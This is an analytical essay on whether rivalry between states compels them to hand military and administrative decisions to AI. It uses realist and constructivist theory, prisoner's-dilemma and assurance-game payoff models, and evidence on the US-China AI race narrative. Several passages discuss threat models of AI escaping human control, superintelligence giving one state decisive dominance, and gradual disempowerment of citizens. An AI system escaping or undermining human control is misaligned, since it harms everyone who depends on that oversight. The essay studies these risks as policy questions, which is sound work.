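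Because adoption is slow, a government has time to see whether delegation helps its rival, but it can't catch up quickly if it waits too long. Before the First World War, Russia had submarines not far behind Britain's, because building them took only a small group of skilled engineers. But it lacked the broad electrical industry that military communications required, and at Tannenberg in 1914 the Germans had access to its army's marching orders. A state that fears falling behind in AI therefore has good reason to invest early in engineers, computing and industry, but less reason to rush into delegation, which it can extend later if it has the people and equipment.

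Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case. Software also spreads more easily than dynamos did, although an army that can install an update overnight will need much longer to retrain the officers who use it.

### The race for general AI

A government might not have that time if the technology were general AI, which would match people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Tinnirello, in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, thinks AI will very likely be used for war, despite the many calls for AI that serves all humanity, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "common good principle".

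An offensive realist can explain why great powers would find Bostrom's principle hard to follow. In Mearsheimer's view, the oceans keep any one state from dominating the world. Superintelligence might let a state overcome that barrier, so each great power would try to build it first and assume that its rivals were trying too. A government's promise to build it for everyone would not reassure anyone who couldn't inspect the work.

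In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also start from anarchy, but make the more defensive assumption that states compete for security rather than dominance. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google and Wang a technology entrepreneur. They argue that AI could make a country richer by turning capital into labour, since enough AI systems running on enough chips would do the work of a skilled workforce. It could also produce what they call superweapons, such as a means of finding every nuclear submarine, which would leave other states at the owner's mercy.

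They also argue that a modern force without AI would be outmatched, so governments would effectively have to rely on automated defence systems. This doesn't follow as stated, because a force can have AI without letting it decide. Their better argument is that dependence builds up through small, sensible steps, each of which saves time or money. Suppose an air force lets software draft its daily flying plan, and after ten years nobody on the staff can draft one by hand. Officers may still sign the plan, but they can no longer reject it and write another. Convenience would be enough to keep this process going, even if rivalry started it.

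Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that rivalry will make governments accept greater risks. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might tolerate a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of an AI system rather than fall behind. If two powers each took an independent 10 per cent risk of a worldwide catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19 per cent. In contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

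Such a gamble makes sense only to a government that thinks defeat is almost as bad as the catastrophe. Some governments might think so, especially if they expected a rival with superintelligence to rule them permanently. But most disputes between great powers have had much lower stakes, and a government that expects to lose only influence or an island doesn't have that reason to risk everyone's survival.

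Hendrycks and colleagues propose that threatened states deter their rivals by threatening sabotage, rather than copy them. Any state that tried to dominate through AI would have to expect others to disrupt its project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on its data centres. This plan is dangerous, and it is aimed more at the development of superintelligence than at everyday delegation on the battlefield. Still, it gives a state that fears a rival's AI an alternative to handing over its own decisions.

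### Governing by machine

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument to the whole of government in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think states have served their people tolerably well because they needed those people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI took over these roles, people could gradually lose their influence over the state without any machine seizing power.

They give three incentives for states to let this happen. The first is geopolitical competition, since countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind those that give AI more power. The second is administrative efficiency, because software can run all night. The third is control over officials, because software doesn't take bribes or build up a following of its own, if the state can keep control of it. Only the first incentive depends on rivalry between states.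 A world government would still find software cheaper than clerks and less likely than army officers to plot against it. Work's remark that autonomous weapons might appeal to authoritarian regimes was about this kind of control, which a dictator may want even with no foreign enemy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems did most of the work, the state would draw most of its taxes from the profits of AI and little from wages. They compare this to countries funded by oil, whose governments can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on them for money. This shift in revenue could weaken a government's ties to its people whether or not AI made the country stronger than its neighbours.

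Rivalry puts only weak and indirect pressure on states to delegate civil administration to machines. Suppose one country lets software grant building permits in an hour, while its neighbour's officials take six months. The first country builds factories sooner, grows a little faster and after twenty years can afford a larger army. In the meantime, the neighbour could hire more officials, simplify its rules or have software check the forms while officials decide the hard cases. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist AI to be displaced eventually by those who don't. That may well happen to firms, but states rarely disappear, and are unlikely to do so because they issue permits slowly.

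*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled at a point where software could draft legal rulings but still made too many mistakes to issue them, governments would have much less to gain from replacing judges.

Rivalry between states has sometimes helped ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states developed more inclusive institutions partly because they needed their citizens' taxes, labour and military service. A government that needed a motivated army and an educated workforce had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. If machines did most of the fighting and the work, rivalry would give it a reason to spend the money on machines instead.

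## The defensive realist view that the pressure depends on conditions

Defensive realists agree with Waltz and Mearsheimer that a state can't count on rescue if its rival delegates decisions to AI first. But even if delegating makes a state stronger, they think the pressure to follow varies with geography, the weapons of the day and, above all, how badly a state would suffer if it held back alone.

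Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that Britain would gain if it alone built a railway, and would be much worse off if only Russia built one. If both built, they would waste their money but keep the balance, so on the whole he favoured building. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentions the possibility that neither side would build. The compulsion claim makes the same oversight easy, because it assumes a rival that has already delegated or is about to.

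### A game of restraint and delegation

Suppose North and South must each decide whether to let AI systems choose when to fire their missiles, and neither knows what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one delegates, it gains an advantage and gets 4, while its rival gets 0. If both delegate, each gets 2. North does better by delegating whatever South does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if South holds back and 2 instead of 0 if South delegates. The same is true for South, so both delegate and get 2, when they could have had 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the two states play only once, the claim that anarchy forces them to delegate holds, though liberals argue that repeated dealings can sustain restraint even with these payoffs.

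The payoffs leave out the danger of delegating, such as firing at a false alarm or losing control of the system. Let c stand for the cost of that danger to the state that delegates. North's payoffs are then:

| | South restrains | South delegates |
|---|---|---|
| North restrains | 3 | 0 |
| North delegates | 4 − c | 2 − c |

At c = 1.5, delegating alone brings 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so North has no reason to exploit South. But if South delegates, North still does better by delegating too, because 0.5 is more than 0. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will also hold back. Jervis uses its older name, the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each chase a rabbit for fear that someone else will do so first.

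If North believes South will restrain with probability p, restraint brings North 3p on average. Delegation brings (4 − c)p + (2 − c)(1 − p), which simplifies to 2 + 2p − c. Restraint is therefore at least as good when p is at least 2 − c. This threshold is 80 per cent when c is 1.2, 50 per cent when c is 1.5, and 20 per cent when c is 1.8. If c is below 1, North does better by delegating even if it is certain that South will restrain, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. At c = 2, restraint is at least as good as delegation whatever South does.

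These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure c for a real weapon. But North's best choice changes with c, even though the two states are in anarchy at every value of c.

The danger affects that choice only if North's leaders believe in it. Suppose the danger actually reduces the payoff from delegating by 2, but a contractor persuades them that it reduces it by only 0.5. They will delegate and expect a payoff of at least 1.5. If South's leaders make the same mistake, both states will actually get 0. Leaders who overestimate the danger may choose not to delegate while a rival gains a real advantage.

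### The cost of holding back alone

According to Jervis, the fear that others will exploit a state's restraint drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see whether trouble on the Continent would grow into a threat, because the sea protected it. Austria was surrounded by strong neighbours, and by the time an aggressor had shown its intentions, Austria would already have been in grave danger. Its chancellor, Metternich, therefore claimed a right to interfere in other states' internal affairs, but British leaders rejected this claim.

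In the game, protection like Britain's raises the payoff for holding back alone. With c still at 1.5 and this payoff at 0, North needs to be one-half confident that South will hold back. If North buries its launchers deep enough to raise the payoff to 0.25, it needs to be only one-third confident. If the payoff reaches 0.5, North needs no confidence at all. But if a surprise attack could destroy North's forces, lowering the payoff to −1, North needs to be three-quarters confident.

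American officials had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. In Jervis's account, opponents of a crash programme thought the country had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, whereas supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the weapon first. Both sides knew that the United States had no protector, but they disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second.

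### Four situations

The offence-defence balance is how much easier or harder it is to attack successfully than to defend, given technology and geography. It affects whether a state gains by striking first and how much it must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. Jervis distinguishes four situations by combining this balance with whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones.

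| | Defence has the advantage | Offence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can tell the two apart | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone | States can show that they mean no harm, but defence is expensive and aggressors may win |
| Outsiders can't tell them apart | Arming alarms others, but a modest response is enough | Most dangerous: states that want only security have to behave like aggressors |

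Suppose one gun in defence offsets three in attack. If North buys 90 guns, South can offset them with 30. Even if South's 30 could also attack, North would need only 10 more in reply, and the arms race would soon stop. If offence had the same three-to-one advantage, South would need 270 guns to offset North's 90, and North would need 810 to offset South's 270.

Governments can also misjudge the balance. Before 1914, most European leaders expected the attacker to win quickly, as Prussia had in 1866 and 1870, so each side had a reason to move first. But trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. If the armies had known this, Jervis writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. At sea, where everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts favoured the defender, the navies began the war by preparing to defend themselves.

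### Where AI fits

Outsiders will usually find it hard to tell whether a state's AI is for attack or defence. The same image-recognition program could help to shoot down incoming missiles or to find an enemy's launchers. Outsiders may learn more from the weapon that the software controls. If a ship's gun can hit only targets within two kilometres, a rival loses little security when software is allowed to fire it, because the rival can stay out of range even if it can't inspect the software.

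Whether AI favours attack or defence is harder to say, partly because the answer may change with scale. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines a common measure of the balance, the amount an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defence. This ratio can change as both sides spend more. If $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defence, $6 million may not be enough to beat $2 million. A wall along half a border is of little use because the attacker can go round it, but doubling its length closes the gap. Before the Second World War, France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of forts, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the Germans took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

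Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in their model of cyberattacks. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attacker and defender search for them independently with equally good tools, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If each finds 10 per cent of the flaws, the attacker can expect to find 9 that the defender has missed. If each finds half, the number rises to 25. If each finds 90 per cent, it falls back to 9, and if each finds them all, it falls to zero. Better tools on both sides therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

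They expect AI and robotics to increase the number of weapons states deploy and the number of flaws states discover, so progress in AI could move a contest along this curve. They think defence against drone swarms may follow the same pattern, but missile defence probably doesn't. If so, AI has no single place in the table of four situations. Cyber conflict could move from the right-hand column to the left as tools improve, and a government might not know how far it had moved.

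A shift towards defence might also make states worse off before it makes them safer, if offence starts with a large advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterring attack then takes heavy spending and any wars are large. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and cheaper.

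*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether technologies have an inherent offence-defence balance, since their effect depends largely on how states use them against each other. Missile defence, for example, protects cities, but a state that could shoot down the few enemy missiles left after its own first strike would have less reason not to strike. The post allows that AI and biotechnology are partly exceptions, and that some efforts to develop defensive technology are promising.

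### Cooperation as self-help

In 1994 Charles Glaser, a defensive realist, argued in *Realists as Optimists* that structural realism gives no general reason to expect states to compete. He kept Waltz's main assumptions but drew a different conclusion. A state that has to look after itself should do whatever makes it safest, and sometimes the safest policy is restraint. A state that races may lose, and if it wins, it may frighten its rival into behaving more dangerously. The other side may cheat on an arms agreement, but a government has to weigh that risk against the risks of an arms race.

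Glaser also wanted states to judge forces by the missions they can perform instead of by raw power. By that standard, North should care more about whether delegation lets South destroy North's launchers than about how much South has delegated. If delegation doesn't give South that ability, North can leave its own officers in charge.

Restraint can also show that a state has no aggressive plans, provided that a state with such plans would have to give up too much to show the same restraint. North could secretly break a promise about software, so it would have to do something visible. It could take the warheads off its missiles and store them an hour's drive away, where South's satellites can watch the road. South then wouldn't need to know whether an officer or a program controls the launchers, because neither could fire a warhead for an hour. But North can safely do this only if an attack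 during that hour wouldn't ruin it. Glaser accepts that competition may be a state's best choice when offence has a large advantage.

### How small doubts can defeat restraint

Two states may fail to restrain themselves even if both would prefer to. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed in their 2004 paper *Arms Races and Negotiations* that even a small chance of facing a government determined to arm can make both states arm.

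The same can happen with delegation in the game between North and South. Suppose each government knows its own estimate of c but not the other's, and that ten estimates are equally likely, from 0.95 to 1.85 in steps of 0.1. A government with any estimate except the lowest prefers mutual restraint to delegating alone. A government with the lowest estimate delegates whatever its rival does, so every other government knows that its rival is at most 90 per cent likely to show restraint. A government at 1.05 needs to be 95 per cent confident of its rival's restraint, so it delegates as well. That leaves at most an 80 per cent chance of restraint, and a government at 1.15 needs 85 per cent, so it also delegates. The same reasoning applies to each higher estimate in turn, until even a government at 1.85 delegates and gets 0.15 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual restraint.

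The chain can break if governments' estimates of c are closer together. If one government in ten puts c at 0.95 and the other nine put it at 1.5, each of the nine needs to be only 50 per cent confident and can be 90 per cent confident.

Baliga and Sjöström also found that talks can prevent an arms race, even when the messages cost nothing to send and bind nobody. If governments determined to arm are rare enough, the two sides can almost always avoid the race by exchanging messages before they decide. Roughly speaking, the messages separate some of the more nervous governments from the rest, so their fear no longer leads calmer governments to arm too. Such talks can help fearful governments, but they can't change the mind of one that would delegate decisions to AI whatever its rival did.

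### The dangers of racing to superintelligence

The more dangerous it is to hand decisions to AI, the less states need to trust each other in order to refrain. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this reasoning against people who want the United States to race China to superintelligence. Supporters believe superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman grant this for the sake of argument, but reply that such an advantage makes the race too dangerous to be worth running.

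If American superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would have a reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. If its spies could steal the research, China might not need to attack, but the United States would lose its lead. A system able to overpower every army would also be the worst one to lose control of, and a race would leave less time to learn how to control it. Even if Americans kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and democracy might not survive.

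They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, their name for an assurance game. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too, so even very imperfect verification could be enough.

But Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government concerned with its own survival would race. The United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent risk that China will build superintelligence instead, and either dominate or lose control. The United States goes ahead on those figures. If an agreement cut the 20 per cent risk to 5 per cent, the United States would do better to stop. Nobody can calculate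 such figures reliably, and an official who believes in the advantage of superintelligence but not in the danger of losing control will still think he is in a prisoner's dilemma.

Their optimism is also limited to superintelligence. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because its military and civilian uses look nearly alike and it will probably be common in both. Their argument therefore gives little help to a government deciding whether to let drones pick targets.

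In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that if the United States races, it could lose to a rival, start a war, or help create AI that nobody controls. They doubt that China is racing now. Miscalculation could lead to war, because AI is harder to count than missiles and each side might overestimate its own. A state might even enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already crippled its forces.

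The political scientist James Fearon is less worried about nuclear deterrence. He thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to track submarines or build a perfect missile defence. Rendall and colleagues answer that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to fire in a crisis. They also give reasons to doubt that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI project. One is that its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But leaders who think this way will also see little danger in building it, so in the game they would set c close to zero.

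Some people see the danger as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that his argument assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington would use the time for safety. Katzke and Futerman add that China might refrain from attacking if it thought it could still win the race, but a race that close would leave the United States no time to spare.

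If AI escapes human control, a state that held back will suffer too. If North and South each run an independent 10 per cent risk of causing a worldwide catastrophe, the combined risk is 19 per cent, and North can reduce it only to 10 per cent by holding back. Leaders who think a catastrophe is likely whatever they do will therefore give the danger less weight in their decision than its size would suggest.

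Since no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI, Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research. They note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would make catastrophe less likely, but it could weaken the case for restraint. If better safety methods cut c from 1.5 to 0.8, each state would do better to delegate, whatever its rival did. Both would then get 1.2, more than from delegating with less safe systems but much less than the 3 they would get from mutual restraint.

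### Confidence in nuclear retaliation

How a state fares if it alone holds back matters most for nuclear weapons. A state with a second-strike capability can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the more confident nuclear states are in that ability, the less likely they are to integrate AI in dangerous ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. A government whose submarines would survive an attack can give officers time to check a warning, so it has less reason to automate its response than one that expects to lose its missiles within minutes.

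North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might therefore find automation more tempting than the United States does. Rendall and colleagues similarly expect automated nuclear decisions to appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, although accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was fully deployed. In most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff.

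Russia fits this explanation less neatly. It has shown interest in uncrewed bombers and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, whereas the head of the US Air Force's strike command said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, so a lack of missiles can hardly be the reason. Horowitz points instead to Russia's perceived weakness in conventional forces, which could make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He thinks how second-strike confidence relates to automation is an empirical question that the coming years will help answer.

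If he is right, a state can make its rival less eager to automate by not threatening the rival's missiles. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both superpowers would benefit if the Soviets protected their missiles better. AI could make these weapons more vulnerable if it helped to track submarines and mobile launchers. Horowitz doubts that it will soon do so reliably. Even if a drone finds a mobile launcher, it has to report the position and a missile has to get there, and by then the launcher will have moved. But a government that feared such tracking might automate anyway.

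Horowitz also suggests that people may at first trust a new technology too much. Disappointment and accidents may then make them trust it too little, until experience brings their expectations into line with what it can do. In the early period, leaders would set c too low, and he thinks AI is most likely to undermine stability then. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. An officer who trusted the machine more might have passed the warning on. Too little trust is also dangerous, because software that quickly recognised a false alarm could give leaders more time to think.

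Armed forces also have their own reasons to be careful. Horowitz stresses that they want their weapons to work and don't like losing control of them, especially nuclear ones. He thinks the danger is greatest when enthusiasm for a system leads a military to deploy it while it is still unreliable.

### The offensive realist reply

An offensive realist can accept all of this as a description of the present and still advise a state to delegate. Favourable conditions may not last, so a government can't rely on them when planning forces that will take ten years to build. Jervis concedes that leaders can't bind their successors, so a rival that is content today may want something else tomorrow. Governments also misread each other. In the 1930s British leaders took Hitler for a man with limited grievances, partly because they thought needless fear had caused the First World War.

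This reply is stronger for AI than it was for battleships, because the conditions can change without rivals seeing it. Suppose c is 1.5 and North holds back because it is 60 per cent confident that South will too. South's engineers then make their software more reliable, which lowers South's c to 0.9. South now does better by delegating, whatever North does, but North still sees the same launchers and doesn't know that its confidence is now misplaced. Mearsheimer's advice to seek a margin of superiority is meant for this kind of uncertainty.

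But a government that can't predict the offence-defence balance also can't be sure that delegating decisions to AI will bring an advantage, or that the software will behave in a war as it did in tests. Assuming the worst is therefore not always the cautious choice. Before 1914, leaders prepared for a war that the attacker would win, and those preparations helped to cause a war that defenders dominated.

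A state can also prepare now and delegate later. North could train its crews on the software but still require an officer to approve each launch, then change that rule within days if South delegated. South might see these preparations as a threat, which could worsen the security dilemma, but North's officers would stay in charge in the meantime.

This kind of preparation doesn't help if South's first move would destroy North's missiles or give South a lasting lead in superintelligence, because North would have no time to change its rule. The offensive realist's advice is therefore most persuasive when a single mistake could cost a state its independence. But a state's own AI systems could also do the most damage if it delegated decisions about nuclear weapons or superintelligence to them.

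## The constructivist reply that the pressure depends on what states believe

In the game between North and South, each government's choice depended partly on how likely it thought the other was to hold back. The game took that estimate as given, but constructivists argue that governments learn it mainly from how they have treated each other. If so, governments themselves create some of the pressure to hand decisions to AI, and they could reduce it without changing their weapons.

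### How strangers become enemies

In *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992), the American political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that the lack of a central authority forces states to play competitive power politics only if they regard each other in certain ways.

He starts with two parties, ego and alter, who meet for the first time. Nobody protects them and both want to survive, but they have no history, so neither has grounds to treat the other as an enemy or a friend. Ego does something, such as putting down a spear. Alter has to guess what this means, and acts on the guess. Ego then interprets that act. After many rounds, each has firm expectations of the other and a settled idea of its own role, perhaps victim or partner.

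Wendt imagines a visit from aliens. We would treat them as enemies if they arrived in a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, but we would probably send a friendly reply if they came in a single ship with what seemed to be a message of peace. No authority stands above humans and aliens in either case, so the difference in our response has to come from what the visitors do and how we understand it.

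Suppose two island states discover each other, and on the first day a nervous patrol boat from one fires at a fishing boat from the other. Twenty years later, both islands keep their navies on alert and teach children about the massacre. If the patrol boat had instead towed the fishing boat home through a storm, the islands might share a lighthouse by then. They could have the same number of warships in both histories, and they would live in anarchy in both, so neither anarchy nor the distribution of power can explain why they are enemies in only one.

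Wendt concludes that self-help is an institution, a set of expectations that lasts because governments keep acting on it. Weapons still matter, but how threatening they seem depends on who owns them. British missiles could have destroyed American cities during the Cold War, as Soviet ones could, but American presidents did not see the British missiles as a threat.

This doesn't make enmity easy to end, since a government that has learned to fear its neighbour usually has reasons. Wendt thought Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, had shown how it can be done. Gorbachev questioned the belief that conflict with the West was inevitable. He then took steps such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and cutting his forces without waiting for a deal, which made it hard for Western governments to keep treating him as an enemy. A realist would point out that the failing Soviet economy could no longer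 support the competition. Both explanations are probably partly right, since a poorer Soviet Union could instead have become more frightened and dangerous.

### Three cultures and a self-fulfilling prophecy

In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt distinguished three cultures of anarchy. In a Hobbesian culture, states see each other as enemies who may try to destroy them. In a Lockean culture, they are rivals who compete and sometimes fight but accept each other's right to exist. In a Kantian culture, they are friends who settle disputes without force and defend each other. Wendt dated the Lockean culture in Europe from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 and the Kantian one from 1945.

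Another state's decision to let AI fire its missiles would mean something different in each culture of anarchy. An enemy's decision could threaten a state's survival. A Lockean rival's might lead to the loss of a disputed island. A friend's would probably lead to talks about whether the software was safe and whether the other state could buy it.

Each culture tends to sustain itself, because a state that others treat as an enemy often starts to behave like one. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a financially sound bank that fails because enough depositors believe it will and withdraw their money.

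The missile game works the same way. At c = 1.5, North should hold back if it is at least 50 per cent confident that South will too. Suppose it is 70 per cent confident. Restraint then brings 2.1 on average and delegation 1.9, so North holds back. If a campaign by weapons makers then lowers its confidence to 40 per cent, although nothing has changed in South, delegation brings 1.3 and restraint 1.2, so North delegates. South sees this and delegates too, which lets the weapons makers claim that they were right and leaves both sides with 0.5 instead of 3.

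The prophecy is self-fulfilling only because South delegated in response to North. If South had been about to delegate anyway, perhaps to save on officers' salaries, North's belief would simply have been correct. Constructivists therefore need evidence of what the other side would have done without the belief to show that the belief created the rivalry.

### Useful weapons that states have ruled out

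Some of constructivists' best evidence comes from weapons that governments had and chose not to use. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald asked why the United States used no nuclear weapons in Korea, in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991. None of those enemies could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, although in Korea and Vietnam their Soviet ally might have. She argues that deterrence is only part of the explanation, and that American leaders came to see nuclear weapons as something a civilised country doesn't use first. Some of them resented this norm. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed. Such complaints are good evidence that the norm existed, because these leaders had no reason to invent it.

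The United States also had practical reasons for restraint. In Korea it had few atomic bombs to spare, because it might need them for a war with the Soviet Union, and there were few suitable targets. Tannenwald accepts that these reasons mattered but doesn't think they were enough to explain the restraint, a judgment that can't be tested by experiment.

Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) studies a weapon that armies had used widely. In 1899 several governments promised not to fire shells whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas, before any militarily useful one existed. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915, which let its officials claim to have kept the promise, and the other armies soon used gas too. But in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both held large stocks and didn't use them against each other on the battlefield.

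Realists attribute this to deterrence, since each side knew that the other could retaliate. Price answers that the same reasoning should have protected cities, yet both sides bombed cities for years even though each could retaliate in kind. Deterrence held for gas partly because governments already regarded gas as a separate and shameful kind of weapon, so using it would clearly have crossed a line. The taboo failed when Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and when Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s.

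If norms can restrain the use of weapons this useful, rivalry doesn't always force a state to use whatever works. But both norms left governments free to own the weapons. A norm against letting software fire without an officer's approval could also leave both sides with software that can. It would be harder to enforce too, because gas leaves burned lungs and a nuclear explosion is hard to miss, but a crater looks the same whether an officer or a program chose the target.

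### How practice can lower the standard

Shared standards can also move towards delegation. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations*, argue that norms come from what armed forces do as well as from what diplomats agree. Engineers, officers and crews settle in practice how much human control is enough when they design a weapon, write its procedures and train on it. They may never discuss the question in public or think of it as a moral one.

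Suppose a navy buys a missile defence system in 1980 that lets an officer study each target for a minute. Its successor allows 20 seconds, and the next one 5. Each committee compares the new system with the last one and finds the change acceptable. By the time diplomats meet to define "meaningful human control", several navies can say that their officers have had 5 seconds to press a button for decades, and ask why anyone objects now.

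Bode and Huelss's constructivism is less hopeful than Wendt's story of Gorbachev. Convenience could keep the process going even without a rival, as with the air force that forgets how to plan by hand. Their argument is more persuasive about the standard that officers come to accept than about why they bought the system, since they may have bought it in response to faster enemy missiles.

### Who says there is an AI race

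The belief that the United States and China are racing to build the most advanced AI is a test of Wendt's theory. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, examines this belief in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter in a 2026 collection edited by Rangeley and Fairfax. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story that China is racing to achieve lasting dominance through superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

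In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu and colleagues followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on how technology companies and investors have used the story. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer by one of the paper's authors, gives much of the evidence. American alarm began in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for general AI, and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

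Others used the argument to resist regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that limits on uses such as facial recognition could let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety tests would let China take the lead. In January 2025, the day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War". Wang's company, Scale AI, had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

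A person who profits from a belief may still hold it sincerely, and the belief may be true. Transformer accepts that some advocates have legitimate concerns. Officials in the Biden administration, who had nothing to sell, came to fear that whichever of the United States and China first built general AI would permanently dominate the other. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, these officials were at first concerned about the misuse of advanced AI in general, but in 2021 and 2022 their concern shifted to China. He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, attribute the wider talk of an AI cold war largely to securitisation, the treatment of an issue as a matter of national security. They trace it to officials and commentators who see AI's military uses as vital to the nation.

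People who agree that they are in a race have favored opposite policies, so they can hardly all be acting under compulsion. The Biden administration tried to win by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, and David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that America would win by selling its technology as widely as possible. Washington later allowed Nvidia to ship a powerful chip, the H200, to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the US government is not consistently racing either.

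### Whether China is racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China is not racing to build general AI. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that general AI is imminent. The government mainly wants AI to raise productivity and help move the economy away from cheap exports. It has also worked on a national AI law and backed a new association for AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

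Transformer adds that China's main national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention general AI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state project. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Several Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download, and it would be odd for the government to allow this if it expected those models to decide a war.

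However, there is also evidence of a race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build general AI. An article for the Lowy Institute describes Chinese laboratories as doggedly pursuing the American ones and well placed to reach superintelligence soon after them. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the editors expect the race to intensify along with the wider rivalry. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and calls both "barely controlled".

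China's lower spending is weak evidence of what its leaders want. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. But Chinese companies have less capital and can't freely buy the best chips, so spending might be low even if the government wanted to race. A secret project would also be unlikely to appear in public plans. Much of the case that China isn't racing comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors, and Rendall and colleagues draw on their work, so these findings aren't independent.

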